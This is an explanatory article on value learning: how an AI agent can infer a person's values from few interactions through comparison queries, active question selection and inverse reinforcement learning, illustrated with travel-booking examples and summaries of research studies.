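# Learning a person's values from few interactions

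## The problem: acting on values that the agent has had little chance to learn

Value learning is AI research on how an agent can find out what a person wants and act on it. The agent might be a robot arm carrying coffee across a desk, or a software assistant booking travel. Its designers cannot write down in advance everything each user cares about, or how much they care about it, so the agent has to work that out from what the user says and does. The value learning entry at LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI alignment, credits Daniel Dewey with an early formulation from 2011. Dewey proposed giving the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" instead of one, with a probability for each that depends on the history of interaction. The agent then takes the action that does best on average across the pool. Many methods in the field still work roughly this way.

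This is hard in practice because the agent sees so little. An *interaction* is anything the person does that the agent can learn from, and an assistant on its first day may have to book the trip after only two or three. The agent can start an interaction itself by asking the person something (a *query*), but there is usually a limit, the *query budget*, on how often it can do that.

### What "values" means here

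Most of this work represents a person's values as a short list of numbers. The researcher picks measurable aspects of an outcome, called *features*, and the person's values are the *weights* that measure how much each feature matters to them. For example, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. A person's values in that experiment were four weights, one each for the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a nearby person, and how upright the cup stayed.

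Critics have pointed out that preferences can be far from a person's considered ethical views. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that model developers have substituted preferences for values, on the assumption, borrowed from economics, that preferences represent values well enough. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that the usual training methods treat all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that preferences mix values with other signals. Someone who picks the cheaper flight may value thrift, be short of money this month, or have misread the fare.

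A weighted sum also makes a substantive ethical assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) allows that each feature can be read as a distinct way of valuing the world, but points out that adding the features up assumes people can always trade one value against another. Someone who refuses to fly because of the climate may sincerely believe that no discount could justify flying. The model can only represent this refusal as a large negative weight on flying, and a large enough discount outweighs any finite weight. A weighted sum does little harm in decisions about coffee cups and travel times, but it becomes less adequate the closer a decision comes to something the person would refuse to put a price on.

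### The reward function, and what one answer does to it

The standard model is a *reward function* that scores an outcome x by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up:

R(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. If x is a whole course of action, such as a robot's path across the desk, φ(x) is the sum of the features along the way. Like most researchers in this area, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) assume in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that the features are known, so the agent only has to learn the weights. This is a strong assumption, but it makes learning from a few interactions feasible, because learning a handful of numbers takes far less data than training a neural network from scratch.

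Suppose an assistant books a person's travel and only two features matter, the price in dollars and the hours spent. The assistant does not know what an hour of the person's time is worth to them. Call that amount v. Then

R(x) = −price(x) − v · hours(x)

The weight on a dollar is fixed at 1 to set the scale, since doubling every weight would leave the ranking of trips unchanged. Before any interaction, the assistant has a *prior*, a set of probabilities over the possible values of v. We assume it is uniform between 0 and 64 dollars an hour, so 5 is as likely as 50 and the average is 32.

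The assistant now makes a *comparison query*, in which it shows the person two options and asks which they prefer. Trip A is an hour shorter than trip B and costs 32 dollars more, so A is better by v − 32. The person picks A. If people never made mistakes, v would have to be above 32, and the assistant could rule out the lower half of the range.

People do make mistakes, though, mostly when the options are close. The usual way to allow for this is the *Bradley-Terry* rule, by which the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in reward:

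P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

When the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As the gap grows, the person becomes nearly certain to pick the better one, and β sets how quickly this happens. With β at 0.1 per dollar, someone whose hour is worth 12 dollars picks A 12% of the time, compared with 73% at 42 dollars and 88% at 52 dollars.

To learn from the answer the assistant applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate v by the probability that a person with that v would have answered as this one did, then rescales so that everything sums to one:

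P(v | answer) ∝ P(answer | v) · P(v)

The result is the *posterior*. Before the answer, A and B were equally likely picks overall, so the rescaling is a factor of two. The value v = 52 becomes 1.76 times as probable as before, and v = 12 falls to about a quarter of its earlier probability. The chance that v exceeds 32 rises from 50% to about 80%, and the average estimate rises from 32 dollars to about 44. No value of v has been ruled out. This matters because a person whose hour is worth 25 dollars would give the same answer about a third of the time, and an assistant that treated every answer as infallible would then permanently rule out the true value.

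The agent updates on the next answer in the same way, using the posterior from the first as the new prior. This requires the answers to be independent of each other once v is fixed.

### From answers to behaviour

Bradley-Terry covers a choice between two options that somebody has put in front of the person. Most of what people do is not like that. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the rule to behaviour by treating nearly anything a person does as a choice from some set of options, even when nobody has listed them. A person is *Boltzmann-rational* if the probability of choosing option c from a set C is

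P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′)), with the sum running over every c′ in C.

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With three trips that score −10, −20 and −30 dollars, and β again at 0.1, the person takes the best one 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by supposing we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some given amount on average, and then choosing the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. This derivation doesn't show whether people really err in this way.

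The main risk is that the agent is wrong about C, the set of options the person could choose from. Suppose it sees the person take a slow train and concludes that they place little value on their time. If the fast train had sold out, the choice is no evidence for that conclusion. The agent knows the options in a comparison query because it wrote them, but for most other behaviour it has to guess what they were.

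### Kinds of interaction

Five kinds come up often. They differ in what the person has to do and in what an agent can learn from them.

| Interaction | In the travel example | What it costs the person | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched choice | The person books a trip for themselves | Nothing extra | How the chosen trip compares with the alternatives, if the agent knows what they were |
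| Demonstration | The person plans a whole trip to show the assistant how | Time and some skill | Many trade-offs at once |
| Correction | The person swaps a connecting flight for a direct one in the assistant's plan | Checking the plan and changing it | That the change is an improvement, but little about the rest |
| Comparison | The person picks trip A or trip B | One judgement | Which of two known options is better |
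| Free-text answer | "I can't stand layovers" | Composing a sentence | Which feature matters, though seldom how much |

Unlike someone giving a demonstration, a person whose choice is merely observed isn't trying to teach anyone. Evidence from such choices can be quite indirect. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which show that someone cared enough to arrange them.

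An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount that cuts the possibilities in half. The noisy answer about the 32-dollar trip carried only about a third of a bit. A demonstration can carry a good deal more, because under the choice model the path shown is probably better than every path not shown. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured this in a small grid world by asking how much of the space of possible weights stayed consistent with five pieces of feedback of one kind. Demonstrations left the least, and emergency stops, where the person halts the robot midway, left the most. With unlimited feedback comparisons came out ahead instead. They can set any two courses of action against each other, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration only ever sets the best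 course against the rest. (The teacher in this analysis never errs, so the amounts are optimistic.)

Free text also avoids the one-bit limit. A person who tells the robot to move faster singles out speed from everything else that differs between two motions. In the user study in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), learning from such remarks performed better and took less time than learning from comparisons, and most users preferred it. But the agent still has to work out what the words mean. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot told to keep out of the water can technically obey by standing still.

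Comparing options can be harder for people than demonstrating, although researchers often assume the opposite. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 144 people teach in four ways, half of them in a game of landing a spacecraft and half by captioning photographs. In the game, choosing the better of two videos took people longer than flying the lander themselves, and they felt less sure of their answers. Marking the good part of a single video was the slowest and most frustrating method. But the lander had only four controls, which may have made demonstrating unusually easy. When Merker and colleagues compared people who chose between options with people who physically guided a robot arm, reported physical demand was 3.8 for the first group and 31.7 for the second. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could easily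 be chance with twelve people in each group. Comparisons clearly took less physical effort than guiding the arm, but the evidence that they take less mental effort is much weaker.

### Why interactions are scarce

The most obvious limit is attention. People have limited working memory, and Merker and colleagues start from the observation that someone teaching a robot will attend to some features and neglect others. A person showing how to carry a knife through a kitchen may keep it well away from the stove but forget about the bystanders. The agent then has only a few interactions to learn from, and they contain almost no information about the features the person neglected.

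Delay adds to this. The 2020 version of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık and colleagues) reports a study in which the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and several participants complained about the wait. The later version assigns every query a cost, which can reflect how long it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets a robot weigh such costs when it decides which kind of interaction to request.

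Some decisions also occur only once. A person usually plans one wedding and picks a surgeon for a particular operation once, so the agent has no past choices of the same kind to learn from. It must apply what it learned from other decisions, which may be impossible even in principle. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights undetermined if the options there never differ in some respect that matters in another environment. For example, booking any number of journeys of equal length teaches an assistant nothing about v.

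### Three aims that need different amounts of data

How much a shortage of interactions matters depends on what the agent needs the person's values for. Recovering the weights themselves is the most demanding aim, followed by predicting what the person would choose. Often the agent only has to make one good decision, which is the least demanding of the three.

In the assistant example, suppose for simplicity that the person's answer was free of error, so v lies between 32 and 64 dollars. This is a poor measurement of v, since about thirty values remain possible to the nearest dollar, but it predicts some choices very well and is nearly useless for others. The person will certainly pay 20 dollars to save an hour, but there is only a 59% chance that they would pay 45. If the only decision today is whether to take a taxi that costs 25 dollars more than the bus and saves an hour, the assistant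 already knows enough to choose the taxi. Learning that v is 47 would not change that decision, because the taxi is the better choice at every value in the range.

There is also a mathematical reason why predicting a person's choices is less demanding than recovering their values. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the weights appear only multiplied together, and their product is enough to predict choices. But unless something fixes the scale, an agent can't tell from those choices whether the person cares strongly or merely chooses consistently.

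Researchers also measure the aims differently. Larian and colleagues report both the ambiguity left in the weights and the *regret*, meaning here the reward the agent loses in new environments by acting on what it learned instead of on the true weights. The two measures can rank types of feedback differently. Emergency stops had left the most ambiguity in the small grid world, but in a maze with lava, with randomly drawn feedback, they produced lower regret than comparisons did. People hit the stop just before the robot enters the lava, and avoiding lava had by far the largest weight. Randomly drawn pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so many of the comparisons were about things that hardly mattered.

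## Choosing questions that narrow the possibilities fastest

Before its first question, the travel assistant knows only that an hour of the person's time is worth between 0 and 64 dollars to them. Each answer rules out part of that range or makes that part less likely, and how large the part is depends on the question. Learning from examples that the agent picks itself is called *active learning*, as opposed to *passive learning*, where the agent doesn't choose its examples.

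### Halving

We assume for now that the person never makes a mistake and that an hour of their time is worth between 0 and 64 dollars to them. The assistant asks whether they would pay 32 dollars to save an hour. If they say yes, it asks about 48 dollars next, and if they say no, it asks about 16. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it from 64 dollars to 1. No series of six yes-or-no questions can guarantee a narrower range, because six answers can come out in only 64 ways, and 64 ranges that are all narrower than a dollar can't cover 64 dollars.

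Compare an assistant that draws its prices at random between 0 and 64. After n questions it knows that v, the value of an hour, lies between the nearest price below it and the nearest price above it. Since v is itself uniform over the range, the n prices and v are n + 1 random points, which divide the range into n + 2 gaps. By symmetry each gap averages 64/(n + 2) dollars. The interval that is still possible consists of the two gaps on either side of v:

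expected width = 2 · 64/(n + 2) = 128/(n + 2)

Six random questions therefore leave 16 dollars on average, and getting down to 1 dollar takes 126.

Most of the waste comes from questions whose answers the assistant could have worked out from earlier answers. For example, someone who would pay 40 dollars would also pay 20. If the assistant drew each random price from the range that is still possible, an answer would leave two thirds of that range on average, and 11 questions would be enough. Asking about the exact middle of the range each time would save only a little more.

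### A single number for fairness

The same search works for other values that come down to one number. Some people think a policy should do the least harm in total, while others think it should protect whoever is worst off. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, represent where someone stands between these views by a number p of at least 1. If a policy harms each group i by an amount sᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight of that group, the overall harm is

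M_p = (w₁s₁^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average harm. Larger harms count for more as p grows, and at infinity only the worst-off group matters. (*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) applies the same family to benefits, where minus infinity is the setting that counts only the worst-off.)

Take two groups of equal weight. Plan X harms both by 5, and plan Y harms one by 8 and the other not at all. Plan Y has the lower average harm, 4 against 5, but plan X is better for the worst-off group. Someone with a p of about 1.5 would be indifferent between the plans, so a person's choice shows whether their p is above or below that value. Becquey and colleagues measure the distance between two values of p by the largest difference they can make to the assessment of any outcome, and they use comparisons to halve the remaining range by that measure. The number of comparisons then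 grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Halving the range of p directly would work poorly, because p has no upper limit and someone with a p of 500 judges nearly every plan as someone with a p of 1,000 does.

Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, not on people. It needed at most 10 comparisons on average and never more than 25, but the result depended on where the search began. In a disaster relief scenario, all the models appeared roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, and they tended to appear more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suspect that the models were adopting whatever position the opening dilemmas seemed to favour. A halving search will settle on some number whether or not the respondent has a stable view, so fast convergence is weak evidence that such a view exists.

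### Several weights at once

Suppose the assistant also needs to know c, the amount the person would pay to avoid a layover, and that c too lies between 0 and 64 dollars. The possible values now form a square, with v along one side and c along the other. If trip A is an hour shorter than trip B, has one layover fewer and costs 64 dollars more, then A is better whenever v + c exceeds 64. The line v + c = 64 runs from corner to corner, and an error-free answer removes everything on one side of it. In general, a comparison cuts the set of possible weights along

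w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0

The cut is a line when there are two unknown weights, a plane when there are three, and the equivalent flat surface when there are more. The difference between the options' features sets its angle.

Many lines halve the square, but they are not equally useful. If every question trades hours against money, the assistant learns v very precisely and nothing about c, and the square shrinks to a long sliver. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) lists four criteria that earlier researchers used to design questions. The two geometric criteria are *choice balance*, which means both answers should be about equally likely, and *post-choice symmetry*, which means the remaining region should be compact. The two practical criteria are that the options must be feasible and that neither may beat the other in every respect.

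In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested cutting planes on people. Participants compared two summaries of how the US system for allocating donor hearts might perform. Each summary had six measures, including the years of life gained per heart and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. The first 30 questions cut the set of possible weights near its centre. If needed, another procedure then eliminated remaining candidates until the weights were known to a set tolerance. The 26 participants answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. In simulations with six weights, 250 randomly chosen questions were not enough to converge.

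The learned weights then predicted 75.8% of each person's answers to ten new random questions. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues allowed a small margin of error, so many of the misses were close. The study left out people who gave up, after about eight questions, so these figures describe fairly patient people.

### Generalised binary search

*Generalised binary search* does the halving on a list of candidate reward functions, so it needs no geometry. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it from yes-or-no questions to questions of the form "what is the right thing to do here?" The algorithm works like this:

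1. For every candidate reward function, work out the best action in every situation.
2. In each situation, add up the probabilities of the candidates that favour each action.
3. Ask about the situation in which the most popular action has the least support.
4. Multiply the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by a large number such as 0.9, and that of every other candidate by a small one such as 0.1. Then rescale.
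5. Repeat, and return the most probable candidate at the end.

With two possible actions, step 3 picks the situation that splits the candidates most evenly, as halving does. Step 4 uses Bayes' rule again, so a wrong answer doesn't permanently rule out any candidate.

Melo and Lopes started with 500 candidates and a simulated expert who was wrong one time in ten. In a driving task with 16,875 situations, about ten questions were enough to single out the correct reward function. A maze with only 900 situations took about 20. The maze gave a reward only at the exit, and Melo and Lopes suggest that many candidates therefore recommended the same moves through large parts of it. What matters is how often the candidates disagree, and the size of the world matters much less. (The correct reward function was always on the list, which an agent in real use can't count on.)

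Choosing questions hardly helps if any reward function is possible, because what the person would do in one situation then gives the agent no information about what they would do in another. The agent has to ask about every situation, and the order makes almost no difference. An assistant can use an answer about one flight to decide about another only because it assumes that the same few weights apply to both.

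*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) uses the same idea to learn how much a user of a language model cares about qualities such as helpfulness and humour. The agent asks the user to compare two responses that it thinks the user is about equally likely to prefer, and each answer reduces the weight on the half of the possibilities that it contradicts. With four qualities, the estimates converged within 20 rounds for simulated users who made no mistakes and within 40 for less reliable ones. In a test with three qualities, responses tailored using chosen questions beat those tailored using random questions about 76% of the time.

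### Volume removal

The candidates so far have agreed or disagreed with an answer outright. Under the Bradley-Terry rule they do so by degrees.

Volume removal extends halving to this case. Each candidate w keeps the fraction P(answer | w) of its probability, and the rest counts as removed. The method selects the question that removes the most on average. With two options, the expected amount removed is 2p(1 − p), where p is the agent's predicted chance that the person picks A. This amount is largest, at one half, when p is 50%.

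In an example from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course slides, a simulated car drove erratically at first, kept to its lane after 30 questions chosen by volume removal, and avoided collisions after 70.

But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the person two identical options achieves the highest possible volume-removal score. Whatever their values, the person picks A half the time, so every candidate loses half its probability and the method counts half the volume as removed. After rescaling, the posterior is unchanged. Volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at a different pair that happens to be informative. Even then, the options may be too similar to judge. In the paper's example, a robot starts with only the information that its speed should be between 0 and 10 metres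 per second, and asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

### Information gain

*Information gain* fixes this by separating two reasons why an answer might be hard to predict:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. E[H(answer | w)] is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the agent knew the person's values, w, and it comes entirely from the person's unreliability. Subtracting it from H(answer) leaves the uncertainty due to not knowing w, which is the only part an answer can reduce. This difference equals the expected drop in the entropy of w.

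The travel example shows the difference. The table uses the same prior and the same β as before.

| Trip A compared with trip B | Chance of picking A | Volume removed | H(answer) | E[H(answer given v)] | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 minutes shorter, 3.20 dollars dearer | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 1 hour shorter, 32 dollars dearer | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
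| 4 hours shorter, 128 dollars dearer | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 4 hours shorter, same price | 97% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The three middle questions all test whether the person values an hour at more than 32 dollars. Volume removal gives them the same score as the question with two identical trips, but their information gain differs by a factor of more than a hundred. Someone who values an hour at 25 dollars would wrongly pick the faster trip a third of the time when it saves one hour, but only 6% of the time when it saves four. The question that offers a four-hour saving for free is also easy to answer, but the assistant already knows what the person will say.

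This advantage depends on the choice model. If people judge prices proportionally, they make as many mistakes over 128 dollars as over 32, and the four-hour question is no better than the one-hour question. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that how well their method works depends on how accurately it models the person.

To compute the score, the agent samples possible weights w from its posterior. For each candidate question, it calculates the probability that the person picks A under each sampled w. The information gain is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the entropies. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

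Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated tasks, and learning was faster with information gain in all of them. They also ran a study with 15 people on two of the simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

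### Planning one question ahead

All these methods are *greedy*, meaning they pick the best next question without considering what to ask afterwards. Planning the whole sequence would be better in principle, but the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

Greedy choice works well when questions have diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds less the more the agent has already asked. Suppose the best set of ten questions would yield 5 bits. At least one of the ten must yield half a bit or more by itself, so the best first question does too. The same reasoning applies to whatever is still missing after each question, so the shortfall shrinks by at least a tenth every time. After ten greedy questions it is at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the 5 bits, and after thirty it is at most about 4%. Bıyık and colleagues prove the general version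 for information gain, showing that an agent that asks about three times as many questions as the best set contains is guaranteed 95% of that set's information.

The guarantee compares only fixed sets of questions, but an agent can change its plan after every answer, and the best adaptive plan may do better than any fixed set. The guarantee also assumes, as the updating does, that answers are independent, which is false if people tire or if early questions influence later answers.

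Greedy choice can fail completely when the agent needs to know a particular fact rather than the weights themselves. Suppose an assistant only needs to know whether two colleagues want the same kind of seat, and each is equally likely to want an aisle or a window. One colleague's answer leaves the chance of a match at 50%, although both answers together would show whether they match. An agent that scores each question by what it reveals about the match would therefore score each one zero and have no reason to ask either.

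### Asking about options the person would reject

A good question need not include anything the person would choose. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a user, Alice, who sets up a flight-booking agent by adjusting its reward function until it picks the right flight, a nonstop for 7 dollars. Alice also dislikes overnight flights, but she forgets to penalise them because the agent never picks one during the set-up. Later the agent books her a cheap one.

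An earlier method, *inverse reward design*, treats the reward function Alice wrote only as evidence about what she wants. This doesn't help much here, because the agent learns only that the nonstop flight was the best one available. The active version asks Alice to choose between reward functions that the agent selects for their information gain. One would lead to a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but by choosing the second she reveals the preference she forgot to mention.

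Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated users, 20 questions and flights described by 20 features. After as few as five questions, choices from even randomly selected small sets of reward functions led to better decisions on new flights than repeated choices from the full list of 10,000. Selecting the sets by information gain did substantially better still, and its lead over random selection grew with time. Mindermann and colleagues think the lead grew because a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains by then. They did not test whether real users can compare reward functions reliably.

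### When the reward function is a neural network

To estimate information gain, the agent must draw samples from its posterior. This is easy with six weights but hard with a neural network, which may have thousands of parameters or far more. A common workaround is to train several networks separately and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but this is slow.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose a faster method called PreferenceEKF. It first trains one network on eight answered comparisons and records how the parameters change during training. It extracts 200 directions from these changes and then adjusts the network only along them. The agent represents its uncertainty as a bell curve in these 200 dimensions, and can draw a hundred networks from it with little computation to score possible questions.

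After each answer, an *extended Kalman filter* updates the bell curve. Engineers use such filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the person's answer, then shifts its estimate in proportion to the prediction error. The shift is larger when the agent was less certain. Each update uses only the latest answer, so the agent never has to retrain on the old ones.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, using 60 questions per task and computer-generated answers, some deliberately wrong. It predicted preferences better than three of the four alternatives and about as well as the fourth, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. None of the methods did well with answers from crowds of real people. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement within the crowd, and designed their method to learn from one person at a time.

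Surprisingly, PreferenceEKF learned only slightly faster with chosen questions than with random ones, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). One reason may be the number of dimensions. When there is one unknown, a random price soon becomes redundant, but 60 comparisons can't cover 200 dimensions, so a random comparison will usually still reveal something new. That can't be the whole explanation, because a group of five separately trained networks learned much faster from chosen questions than from random ones on the same tasks.

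## Inferring values from watched behaviour

Every question in the previous section took up some of the person's attention, but an agent can also learn from what people do anyway. If an assistant sees someone take the express train to the airport, it gets evidence of how much they value their time without having to ask. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the general method for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

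### From behaviour to reward

The inputs are a record of behaviour, a model of the environment, and an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. The model lists the *states* a person can be in, the *actions* they can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to any other state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The record may contain a whole policy, but it usually contains only a path, which is the sequence of states the person passed through and the actions they took there.

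Suppose a person has to get from home to the airport. The direct train costs 40 dollars and takes an hour. The bus into town costs 4 dollars and also takes an hour. From town, they can continue by taxi (30 dollars, half an hour) or local bus (2 dollars, an hour and a half). As before, the assistant wants to learn v, the value of an hour of the person's time.

The person takes the train. The bus takes just as long and costs 36 dollars less, but it only goes as far as town, so the first step alone doesn't show whether the train is a waste of money. IRL therefore scores each action by its long-run value Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the most the person could collect from then on. If an hour is worth 40 dollars to them, the train has a value of −80 and the bus, followed by a taxi, has a value of −94. If an hour is worth 12 dollars, the train has a value of −52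 and the bus −36.

The Boltzmann rule then applies to these long-run values:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), with the sum running over every action b available in s.

With β again at 0.1 per dollar, a person who values an hour at 40 dollars takes the train 80% of the time, and one who values an hour at 12 dollars takes it 17% of the time. The assistant multiplies the prior probability of each v by the probability of the observed choice under that v, just as it did with answers to queries. If it sees several steps, it multiplies in the probability of each one. This method, *Bayesian IRL*, produces a posterior over reward functions. Most of the computing time goes into Q, because the assistant has to work out the best plan under every reward function it considers.

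Some methods return a single reward function instead. When Ng and Russell proposed the original form of *inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, they looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes another approach, which is to look for weights whose best policy has the same expected feature totals as the person's behaviour. In the travel example, the assistant would look for a v that leads to the same average spending and average hours on the road.

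Simply copying the person's past choices fails when the situation changes. Suppose the train is cancelled and the person has to go through town. The assistant has never seen them there, so it has nothing to copy, but it can still use their earlier choice of the train to estimate v. If people made no mistakes, that choice would mean v is above about 23 dollars. In town, the taxi is the better choice when v is above 28 dollars, so under the uniform prior there is an 87% chance that this person would want the taxi.

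Inferring values from behaviour depends on the agent's model of the environment. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may well prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. An agent that doesn't know how difficult the paths are would conclude that the expert likes carrots better. The paper's proposed algorithm therefore explores the environment while it learns from the expert.

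### Why one task is not enough

In the travel example, the assistant assumed that the person cares only about price and time. Without such a strong assumption, behaviour in a single task cannot determine the reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything the person does. Many sensible reward functions usually fit the behaviour too. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) gives the example of someone who puts a vase in the middle of a table. That person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup.

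Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would single it out. Suppose we change a person's reward function by adding a 10-dollar bonus for arriving in town and a 10-dollar charge for leaving it. Every route to the airport has the same total as before, so no number of airport trips can reveal whether the person's reward function includes the bonus and charge. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that even an agent that knows exactly how often the person takes each action can identify the reward only up to adjustments of this sort. These adjustments matter as soon as the task changes. If the assistant plans a day that ends in town, no charge for leaving cancels the bonus, so an assistant that wrongly inferred the bonus may book an evening there that the person doesn't want.

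Watched behaviour reveals more about a person's values in some environments than in others. In an example from Larian and colleagues, a reward function learned in one small grid world also works in a second, but one learned only in the second can cause errors in the first.

### Learning from one person across many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) worked out how much an agent can learn by serving the same person in many tasks. The reward in each task is the sum θ + R. The agent knows R, which represents the goal of the task, but has to learn θ, which represents what the person cares about in every task. When a car parks itself, for example, R is the reward for ending up in the space, and θ covers things like not boxing in the neighbours. θ is a vector with one entry between −1 and 1 for each state.

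Even if the agent saw every possible task, some harmless ambiguity about θ would remain. Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of θ lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by the same constant in every state, and adding such a constant never changes a decision. They remove the ambiguity by setting the entry for one reference state to zero, which leaves d unknown entries.

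If the agent can choose the tasks, it can learn θ extremely fast. It sets up a world where, from every state except the reference state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state and stay there. It also attaches a task reward R(s) to each state. Staying in s shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The choice therefore shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s), much as the travel assistant's question showed whether an hour was worth more than 32 dollars. One demonstration gives this comparison for all d states at once, so the agent can run d halving searches in parallel.

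After n demonstrations, each entry is known to within 1/2ⁿ, so an accuracy ε of 0.1 takes four demonstrations (three only reach 0.125). The number needed grows as log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. But each demonstration is very large; with ten unknowns, it shows what the person would do in ten different states, so four demonstrations contain 40 yes-or-no answers. If the person showed one path at a time, the agent would need 40 paths.

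**If the tasks come from outside**, the agent has to take them as they arrive. It proposes a policy for each one. If the proposal costs the person no more than ε compared with their own best policy, they accept it. Otherwise it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they wanted. The agent learns from its mistakes as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains the true θ.
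2. In each task, act as if θ were at the centre of the ellipsoid.
3. After a mistake, cut the ellipsoid through its centre and discard the half that the demonstration rules out.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continue.

The demonstration shows which half to discard. The agent's policy was at least as good as the person's under the θ at the centre, but worse by more than ε under the true θ. The true θ must therefore lie on the side of the cut where the person's policy does better.

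Step 4 adds back much of what step 3 removed. Each mistake is only certain to shrink the volume by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is about 4% when d is 10. The first ellipsoid is a sphere of radius √d around all the possible values. The last can't have less volume than a sphere of radius ε/4, because the cuts never remove values very close to the true θ. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage per mistake gives the guarantee:

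mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

For ten unknowns and an ε of 0.1, this is 220 × 4.84, or about 1,065 mistakes.

A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but there is a limit. Amin and colleagues describe an opponent who always picks the task where the agent is least sure of one entry of θ, so that the agent is wrong half the time. Going through all d entries causes d/2 mistakes and only halves the uncertainty. The worst-case number of mistakes must therefore grow at least as fast as d·log(1/ε). For the same ten unknowns, that is very roughly 15 to 20 mistakes, far below the maximum that the ellipsoid method guarantees.

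The figures of 4 and 1,065 also measure different things. The four demonstrations reveal θ itself. The 1,065 is an upper bound on mistakes over an unlimited number of tasks, however awkward, and the agent may never learn θ. If the same task comes up every day, for example, the agent can avoid further mistakes by copying the first demonstration. Real tasks are probably much easier than those the opponent chooses in the proof. For the guarantee to hold, someone must also do the work of checking the agent's proposal in every task.

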